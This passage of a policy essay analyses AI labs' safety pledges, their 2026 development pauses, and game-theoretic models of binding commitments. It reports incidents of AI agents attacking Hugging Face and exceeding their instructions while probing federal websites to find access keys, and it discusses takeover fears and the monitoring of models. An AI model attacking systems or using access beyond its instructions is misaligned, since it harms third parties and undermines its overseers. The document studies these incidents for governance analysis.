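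### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and promises made to governments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that its framework tracks, saying that it would handle the problem through other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The most likely reason for the difference seems to be ordinary disagreement about which risks belong in such a document. Both companies had access to much the same research, so learning alone doesn't explain it, and neither change gave the company an obvious competitive advantage. OpenAI's revision, made ten months before Anthropic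 gave up its pledge to pause, also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

The labs have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. The companies faced no penalty for ignoring the commitments, which included testing models before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models and developing ways to label AI-generated content.

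Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so we can't use them to count the companies that broke their word. A lab with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might sensibly keep quiet to avoid helping thieves. But a rival reading the same public record would know no more than Wang and colleagues, and so would have little to respond to. The study also scored companies only once, so a low score might mean that a company never began to keep a promise or that it abandoned one, and time inconsistency would explain only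 the abandonment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed in principle not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By GovAI's count, 12 companies had such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original signatories had still not published one a year after the deadline. Some companies probably signed because signing was easy and nothing would happen if they didn't follow through. Competition is a poor explanation for these failures, because writing a framework is a small burden compared with a pause, and a company's rivals would hardly notice the delay.

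### Did Anthropic's pledge change what rivals did?

Anthropic says its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Some companies have also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. GovAI agrees that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

The timing and the resemblance between the documents fit this account, but the companies also had other reasons to publish such policies. METR had proposed the idea to the whole field, and the British government was asking labs for these policies in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have published something similar without Anthropic's example, though probably later and perhaps in a different form.

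There is much less evidence that the pledge led rivals to sacrifice anything for the sake of caution. Publishing a framework is a weak sign, since a small team can write one in a few months. The classifiers are a better sign, since a lab has to pay to run them and they sometimes block harmless requests. Nobody has shown that a competitor delayed a model between 2023 and 2025 because Anthropic had promised to delay its own under certain conditions. Anthropic concluded that its thresholds had done little to build agreement about the risks.

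Anthropic's pledge may have had its most lasting influence on legislation, by helping to shape the American state laws and European rules that build on safety frameworks. That influence has outlasted the pause clause because laws stay in force when the company that inspired them changes its policy. But these laws mainly adopted the duty to have and publish a framework, rather than the promise to pause.

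Anthropic's version 3.0 could also influence other companies. GovAI worried that they would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports that Anthropic did. If a lab has less reason to be cautious when its rivals are less cautious, this could happen even if Anthropic had good reasons that don't apply to the other companies.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI halted development of its models after the attack became public, which complicates the view that competition steadily wears down restraint.

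In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model called Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had found Astra far better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks, and possibly able to discover and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's rules required safeguards at that level even during development, so the pause was partly the result of a pledge.

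OpenAI was rewriting those rules at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the revision to Astra's approach to the threshold and reported that new monitoring of the company's models would add about 20% in computing costs. OpenAI didn't use the revision to avoid the label, as a lab might when it rewrites a rule just as a model approaches it. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about a month after the first reports of a pause, so the pledge seems to have influenced how OpenAI released the model without delaying it for very long.

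On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites during the summer. In one case they had found keys that software developers use to access Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Hours later, the company paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and warned that it expected to pause again (quoted in Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

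Three days later, OpenAI postponed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

OpenAI presented these September delays as responses to what it had found in its own systems, and the learning explanation fits them best. The incidents were specific, and they made the company more cautious. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI had more to lose from carrying on. Former researchers had published alarming warnings, employees had resigned, and lawmakers were demanding safeguards. Both explanations are probably true, because an incident teaches a lab about its models and also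 makes it riskier to ignore what it has learned.

OpenAI was slowing down but did not want to do so alone. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult. In the same period, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A company that can't serve all its existing customers may lose less than usual by holding back its next model.

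### Anthropic's delay

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that all frontier AI development should slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if it were as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

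He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive or act independently in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about the real problem by studying them longer. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour researchers want to understand, so extra time is now more useful.

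Amodei described new evidence about the danger and became more cautious because of it, which is how learning should work. His change of view also makes the decision of February 2026 look awkward. Anthropic had written its pause clause for the day when models became dangerous enough to need a pause. It dropped the clause, and within seven months its chief executive was arguing that the time to slow down had come.

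*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November, so the delay it announced at the end of that month is at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

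Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. The company had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Amodei said that the decision was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. But Anthropic was also under a lot of pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in the preceding months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe lab, and days later, when its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Such pressure can make caution a lab's best response even without a promise, and it is hard to say how much of Anthropic's decision came from pressure and how much from evidence about the models.

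Anthropic's shares rose that morning, but perhaps not because of the delay. Nolan also reported rumours from the weekend before that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but they could still have pushed the price up. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay would make little difference, or that a more careful company was less likely to face lawsuits and harsh regulation.

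OpenAI paused in July, August and September, and Anthropic delayed its own training two months later. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported. This sequence is encouraging for anyone who hopes that caution is a complement, with one lab's restraint encouraging another's, but the two companies were reacting to the same events, so neither was necessarily following the other. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. To show that one lab's restraint caused another's, we would need a case in which a lab slowed down in response to a rival without having had the same scare.

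### The 14-day wait

Anthropic had already begun the delay when it announced it. The 14-day waiting period is a promise about the future, so it better tests whether the company can commit itself. Lotz describes the waiting period as experimental, which will make it easy to drop without embarrassment. Because the wait is so short, keeping it while a rival pulls ahead would be only modest evidence against time inconsistency. If Anthropic drops it after a competitor's release without citing new evidence about the danger, the theory of time inconsistency will have passed its clearest test so far.

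Some critics think a promise of this size is too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Since the United States isn't many years ahead of China, slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one.

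Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. But he adds, in brackets, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise is broader than the one the company withdrew in February, since it would mean giving up on building AI altogether. It is also far vaguer. The old policy named capabilities that would trigger a pause and safeguards that would end it, so an outsider could at least argue that Anthropic had reached the point where it should stop. The new promise depends only on what Anthropic believes, and Anthropic will have to decide that when it has the most to lose by stopping.

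## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A lab can make its pledge conditional, promising strict safeguards while its competitors are careful and looser ones if they are not. A term that changes the lab's duty according to what competitors do is a *rival-contingent clause*. Anthropic's 2024 footnote about developers without equivalent safeguards was an early example, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since written longer clauses. A lab that loosens its safeguards under such a clause hasn't broken its pledge and doesn't need to amend it.

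### A promise to match

The table shows the earlier game in which caution is a complement, with each lab limited to choosing 5 or 3. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B chooses 5 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 5 | 30, 30 | 12, 32 |
| A chooses 3 | 32, 12 | 18, 18 |

Each lab earns more by choosing 3 whatever the other does, so without promises both choose 3 and earn 18. If A binds itself to 5 unconditionally, B chooses 3 and A earns only 12. But if A promises to choose 5 when B does and 3 when B doesn't, B earns 30 by choosing 5 and 18 by choosing 3, so it chooses 5 and A earns 30 too.

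B can believe A's threat to relax because A would prefer 18 to 12. A's promise to stay careful if B does is harder to believe, since A could earn 32 by dropping to 3 once B has settled on 5. The conditional pledge therefore reduces time inconsistency but doesn't remove it. A gains 2 by breaking the pledge when B is careful, whereas a lab that had promised unconditionally to stay careful would gain 6 by breaking its promise when its rival is careless.

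A clause that merely permits a lab to relax its pledge therefore adds little, because the lab would have wanted to relax it anyway. Writing the deviation into the text in advance is more honest than making a promise the lab won't keep, but to change a rival's behaviour, the lab must combine the threat to relax with a believable promise of restraint.

B does better by being careful as long as A misjudges B's choice less than 37.5% of the time, so A's information about B need not be very good. But if both labs follow the rule "we relax if you relax" and neither has a duty to tighten its safeguards again, mutual restraint can end by accident. Suppose A wrongly concludes that B has relaxed, and drops to 3. B sees a real relaxation and follows. Each lab then faces a rival that really is careless, and both are stuck at 18. If each lab has a 5% chance of making this mistake at each review, there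 is a 64% chance that at least one of them will make it within ten reviews.

### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most generous commitment of this type. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

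The incentives are good, since a careful rival gets help and a careless one gets competition. But OpenAI's charter names no outside judge and no standard of proof, so in practice OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. OpenAI would have to make that decision just when conceding would hurt it most, and it could avoid the duty without breaking its word by judging that the rival's values fall short. A promise to be careful alongside a careful rival needs a binding mechanism, and the charter has none.

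The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite case, a careless rival. The framework calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. If another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The full framework adds that OpenAI will share information to show that its safeguards are more protective.

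OpenAI itself judges whether all four conditions are met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet when the rival has been more reckless, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once the first is widely available.

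Still, the clause has two good features. OpenAI needs firm evidence before it relaxes its safeguards, so it stays bound when it is unsure, which guards against the accidental slide. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, and it weakens deterrence only a little. If B drops to 3 in the matching game and A drops only to 4, B earns 25, which is still less than the 30 it gets from caution, and A earns 16. A careless lab loses part of its advantage over OpenAI without OpenAI having to copy it. But the clause won't deter a rival that never meant to be careful, and it doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves.

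OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework requires public acknowledgement only for adjustments made under the clause, so OpenAI could relax its safeguard requirements somewhat through this ordinary judgement without anyone outside noticing.

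### Anthropic's three scenarios

In Appendix A of its current policy, Anthropic makes promises for three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** As described earlier, it delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it is clearly ahead. The clause covers a highly capable model that it already has or will imminently develop.
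- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to develop one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk, and delays if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If it has strong evidence that a rival has significantly improved on one of its safeguards, at a cost Anthropic could match, it makes a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay anything.

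This arrangement does not require Anthropic to delay when it is level with its rivals and one of them is careless, which is the case that matters most for a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time.

Uncertainty also affects Anthropic's pledge in the opposite way from OpenAI's. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, whereas OpenAI needs strong evidence about a rival before it can relax. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Competitors' secrecy tends to release Anthropic from its pledge, because hidden progress makes it harder to establish that Anthropic is ahead and hidden safeguards make it harder to establish that everyone is being careful.

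Under the lead clause, a rival that closes the gap brings Anthropic back into the race, however good or bad the rival's safeguards are. This removes some of the reward for catching up, since the rival can't expect Anthropic to stand still while it is overtaken. The clause about strong safety measures depends on how careful the least careful rival is. If three competitors are cautious and a fourth is not, Anthropic's promise to match the three no longer applies.

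Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other labs have already created, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to get governments to act. These rules make it harder to justify a decision by pointing to rivals, but only people within Anthropic's own governance can block it.

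### What an exception should cost

Economists have studied how to write exceptions into rules for governments that are tempted to break them. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that lets a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does set interest rates, but can overrule her if it accepts a penalty. The appointment achieves nothing if there is no penalty, and if overruling is impossible, the banker does too little about a severe shock. The best penalty is somewhere in between. The banker then follows her own judgement in ordinary times, and in a crisis she moves policy close enough to what the government wants that it never overrules her.

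The same idea works in the matching game. Suppose A must pay a fee of 4 whenever it chooses 3, whatever its reason. If B stays careful, A earns 28 by relaxing and 30 by staying at 5. If B relaxes, A earns 14 by relaxing and 12 by staying at 5. A therefore relaxes only if B does, and B, knowing this, stays careful. Any fee between 2 and 6 has this effect. Nobody has to prove what B did, and A gains nothing by pretending that B has relaxed. OpenAI's public acknowledgement is a small fee of this kind, but it won't be enough if a lab minds the embarrassment less than it values the gain from relaxing while its rival stays careful.

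In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also have a genuine need for money. Outsiders cannot check which reason is behind the spending, so a rule cannot depend on it. They proved that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, which applies whatever reason the person gives. Under certain conditions on how needs are distributed, the best rule contains only that minimum and leaves the person free to choose any amount above it.

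This suggests that a lab should treat reasons for weakening a pledge differently depending on who can verify them. A clause can reasonably refer to a rival's release of a dangerous model or to the rival's safeguards, because outsiders can see the release and can often test the safeguards. They can't see the internal evidence that convinces a lab its own safeguard is unnecessary, and if a clause accepts such evidence, the lab will be tempted to find it. A fixed minimum works better there. Anthropic has one for chemical and biological weapons, where it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better whatever other companies do. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the careless rival also sets a minimum, but that minimum drops if the rival weakens its safeguards. A fixed minimum also prevents a lab from going lower when it has a good reason to, and labs have been wrong about their own rules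 often enough to make this a serious drawback.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Anthropic's lead clause combines a safety condition with a limit on delay. Whether the company can satisfy both depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) works out how productive that research must be in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

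In Gan's model a regulator makes two promises: the chance of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and no level of capability will arrive more than a fixed number of months late. The limit on delay stands for the lead over a rival, whose behaviour is outside the model. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. The two promises are compatible only if the productivity of safety research is at least

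ln(h/c) / [g(T + L)],

where h is the monthly hazard of operating the final model without any protection, c is the ceiling, T is how long development takes at full speed and L is the permitted delay. The rate g is how fast knowledge grows if all computing power goes into safety research of benchmark productivity. At that benchmark, a month of research at the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger.

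Gan takes most of the inputs from the same AI Futures Project scenario, with 18 months of development at full speed. The final model has an unprotected hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Knowledge must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, or halve it 5.8 times. With every chip doing safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. If the rival allows a year's delay, 30 months are available, so the minimum productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the benchmark.

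The same formula gives 0.72 with a permitted delay of six months and 0.95 with no delay. Even these figures are too generous, because a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final model.

Gan also gives a plan that works. The lab puts all its computing power into safety for a year and then follows the original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and keep the rest on safety research. The lab can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the benchmark. At that level the probability of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed in the benchmark case. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years.

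Many forecasters put the risk far below 75%. Gan finds that the productivity bounds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If a lab faced a lower risk but kept the original ceiling, its safety research would not need to be as productive.

If productivity turns out too low, a lab has to break one of its promises. If it abandons its limit on risk, it may seem to have yielded to temptation, even though it could not have kept all its promises. Anthropic's clause at least settles the matter in advance by ending the duty to delay when the lead runs out, whether or not the risk is contained. A rival that reads the clause can infer that it only needs to catch up to end that duty.

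### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on which its two clauses about delay depend. Under the policy, the threshold is met if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the progress seems likely to accelerate further.

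Anthropic made the announcement in stages, in the filings for its public share offering. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then stated in the next amendment, filed on November 10, that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. On November 9, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

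METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had just spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and its tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It is also hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

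Anthropic may have met the threshold earlier. Its public August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed less certainty and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not.

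Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also estimated that for overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. On simple assumptions, that would require researchers to be four to nine times as productive as before.

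Anthropic had revised this threshold on July 8, a week before the date METR examined. Under the revision, the threshold would not count as met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. The timing is awkward, but Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. That counts against the suspicion that a lab will always judge itself to be just below its threshold. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose that it has met such a threshold, and because the declaration may not have obliged Anthropic to slow down.

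The text of Appendix A suggests that it did not. Anthropic's duties to delay apply to a highly capable *model*, and the company had said that a rate of progress met the threshold but that its newest model did not. Even if Anthropic would "imminently develop" such a model, which is enough under the lead clause, that clause also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic had not made that case to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the original filing as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The clause about strong safety measures requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor has the danger contained, and Amodei was calling for legislation because he thought the whole industry needed to slow down. The clause about better safeguards never requires a delay.

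On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do now apply. They include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, doing ambitious security research, and systematically testing its models' alignment. Any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information must also go to an outside reviewer.

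Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next training run voluntarily, not under Appendix A. An outsider could not have established that the lead clause applied without knowing how far ahead Anthropic was, and Anthropic withheld from its competitors the forecasts and measurements that might have shown this.

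## What a binding mechanism must do, and how renegotiation defeats it

Anthropic can end its voluntary delay whenever it chooses. A lab that wants rivals to rely on its pledge needs a mechanism that still binds it after those rivals have responded.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes many ways in which people bind themselves. Some remove an option. For example, a board that cannot meet again for months can send an agent to buy on its behalf, with instructions that set a maximum price. Others leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Paying more than $16,000 would now cost over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000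 or lose the sale.

A lab can rarely remove the option of training or releasing a model, so most of the mechanisms available to it work by penalizing that choice. Schelling noted that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its promises.

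### How large the penalty must be

In the game where caution is a complement, A promises 5, B responds with 3.5, and A can then gain 5.06 by dropping to 2.75. Let F be the penalty for breaking the promise and p the probability that A actually pays it. If A cares only about its average payoff, it keeps the promise when

p × F > 5.06.

If enforcement is certain, a penalty slightly above 5.06 is enough. If the chance of enforcement is 50%, the penalty must exceed 10.1, and if it is 10%, the penalty must exceed 50.6. The chance is easy to overestimate, because someone has to discover the breach, prove it and then act. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of success, A is penalized only about half the time.

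It is easier to prove whether a promise was kept when it concerns something outsiders can see. Schelling advised tying commitments to visible acts, even if the line between keeping and breaking them is somewhat arbitrary. For example, an employer who can't watch for theft might treat a certain loss of stock as evidence of it. By the same reasoning, a promise not to start a training run before a given date binds a lab more tightly than a promise to keep risk acceptable. However, a lab can keep the first promise by waiting until the date and doing nothing useful in the meantime.

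The enforcer must also want to act. A large customer might threaten to cancel its contract if a lab cuts its safety testing, but cancelling would leave the customer without a model it needs. If the lab cuts testing anyway, both would rather drop the threat. Fines avoid this problem. Baliga and Sjöström point out in *Contracting with Third Parties* that a fine only moves money from one person to another, so the two can't both gain by waiving it.

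Penalties that grow with the size of the breach can fail to prevent small breaches. When A relaxes from 5, it gains 4.5 per unit at first. If the expected penalty is 3 per unit, A will relax to 4.25 and accept the penalty. A flat penalty for any shortfall would prevent this if someone can detect small breaches.

Even a weak mechanism can support a modest pledge. If the expected penalty is 1, B can believe any promise by A up to about 3.33. By promising that much, A earns 15.1, which is more than two-thirds of the way from its Nash payoff of 12 to the 16.5 it earns with full commitment. A weakly bound lab may therefore do better to promise less than 5, since its rival would not believe a promise of 5.

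None of this matters if A can easily rewrite the promise. If A loses 1 in embarrassment by amending the promise and 50 in penalties by breaking it, A will amend it. One remedy is a notice period long enough for B to respond before the amendment takes effect. A would then have no competitive reason to amend, though it could still remove a safeguard that had proved useless. Anthropic's policy requires no such notice.

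### Contracts that both sides want to cancel

A teacher who wants her pupils to study announces a test for Tuesday, and they study on Monday. Everyone would then be happier if she cancelled the test, but pupils who expect her to cancel won't study. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) use this example in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* to show why agreements often fail to survive until they are needed. Courts do not usually stop the parties to a contract from replacing it if they all agree.

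The house buyer's bet has the same weakness. The seller can find the person on the other side of the bet and offer them a modest sum to cancel it. If they refuse, the seller will accept $16,000, the buyer will win the bet, and they will get nothing. So they have good reason to take the money.

Now suppose A signs a contract to pay a charity 6 if its caution falls below 5, and the charity cares only about money. Once B has chosen 3.5, A offers the charity 1 to cancel the contract. The charity accepts, because A would otherwise keep its promise and pay nothing. Even after paying the charity, A is 4.06 better off than if it had kept its promise. B can foresee this, so it ignores the contract, and both labs choose 2. The contract fails even though the penalty was large enough to deter A and a court would have enforced it.

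*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyses a firm that tries to keep a competitor out by promising its workers high severance pay. Because firing people would be expensive, the firm would keep output high even after the competitor arrived, which makes entry unattractive. But if the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can both gain by cutting the severance pay and sharing the savings. When the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract therefore does not deter entry.

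A contract that can be renegotiated regains some force if one side knows something the other doesn't. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives an example in which the holder of a contract sees its partner's actions but not the rival's. When the partner asks for new terms, the holder suspects that the rival has done nothing to justify them, and refuses. In another of the paper's examples, the same ignorance does not protect the contract, so it is not a dependable safeguard. It would also be awkward for AI, because a holder who can't judge a lab's reasons will sometimes refuse a release that the evidence supports.

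Schelling suggested other obstacles to renegotiation. The buyer could make bets with so many people that finding and paying them all would cost too much. Or the holder could be an institution that holds such contracts as a business and would lose that business if it ever released a client from one. The second idea relies on reputation again, but the reputation belongs to an institution that expects to hold many such contracts, not to a lab that may be in the last rounds of its race.

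### Who should hold the power of release

The charity sold its release cheaply because it lost nothing when A relaxed. Other holders would behave differently.

| Holder of the right to release A | Effect on the holder if A drops from 5 to 2.75 | Would it agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival, B | Loses 16.88 | No |
| A charity that cares only about money | None | Yes, for a small payment |
| An investor with a tenth of A's payoff | Gains 0.51 | Yes, for nothing |
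| A safety body that values each unit of caution at 3 | Loses 6.75 | Not in full |

B is a reliable holder here because it would lose 16.88 from a release, and A would pay at most 5.06 for one. The safety body would also refuse to let A drop to 2.75, but it would sell a smaller concession. If A dropped to 4.25, the body would lose 2.25 and A would gain 2.81, so they could agree on a price between the two. The body would refuse every concession only if it valued each unit of caution at 4.5 or more. A body that cannot accept money would be safer, though a lab could still offer other favours, such as access or influence.

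A rival can be a poor holder of a lab's commitment. In the 12-unit market, B gains when A abandons its plan, so it would release A for free. A rival lab might also refuse to release A from a safeguard that had proved useless, because the safeguard slowed A down. If both labs would profit from relaxing their safeguards together, they could release each other and leave the public with the extra risk.

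The power to release a lab from its commitment should belong to someone who loses when the lab relaxes for competitive reasons but not when it drops a rule that has stopped being useful. People who would suffer in a catastrophe fit this description better than investors or competitors do, but they need a representative who can judge the technical evidence. Removing the power of release altogether would avoid having to choose a holder, but it would make mistakes permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of interactions between AI agents, and the same danger applies to the companies that build them.

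### Managers' pay and secret side deals

A company can also bind itself through its managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose how to pay managers who will then compete with each other. When firms compete on quantity, owners reward output by more than it adds to profit, to make their managers more aggressive. When firms compete on price with differentiated goods, owners reward output by less than it adds to profit, to make their managers less aggressive.

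In the complements game, suppose A's board pays its chief executive a bonus of 4.5 for each unit of caution, in the same units as A's payoff. The executive now wants to choose 5 when B chooses 3.5, so A is no longer tempted to relax. If B's board also chooses its best bonus, both boards settle on 6, both labs choose 8, and each earns 48 before paying its executive. In the 12-unit market, by contrast, rewarding managers for output leads each firm to make 4.8 units and cuts its earnings from 16 to 11.52.

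The bonus influences B only if B can see it. If B expects A's executive to have a bonus and chooses 3.5, A's board can secretly cancel the bonus and earn 21.56. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts generally add no commitment when the owner and manager have the same attitudes to income and effort and an ordinary contract could solve the problems between them. But these conditions often fail in practice, and terms that a company writes for ordinary reasons, such as motivating a manager or sharing risk, can then commit it as a side effect.

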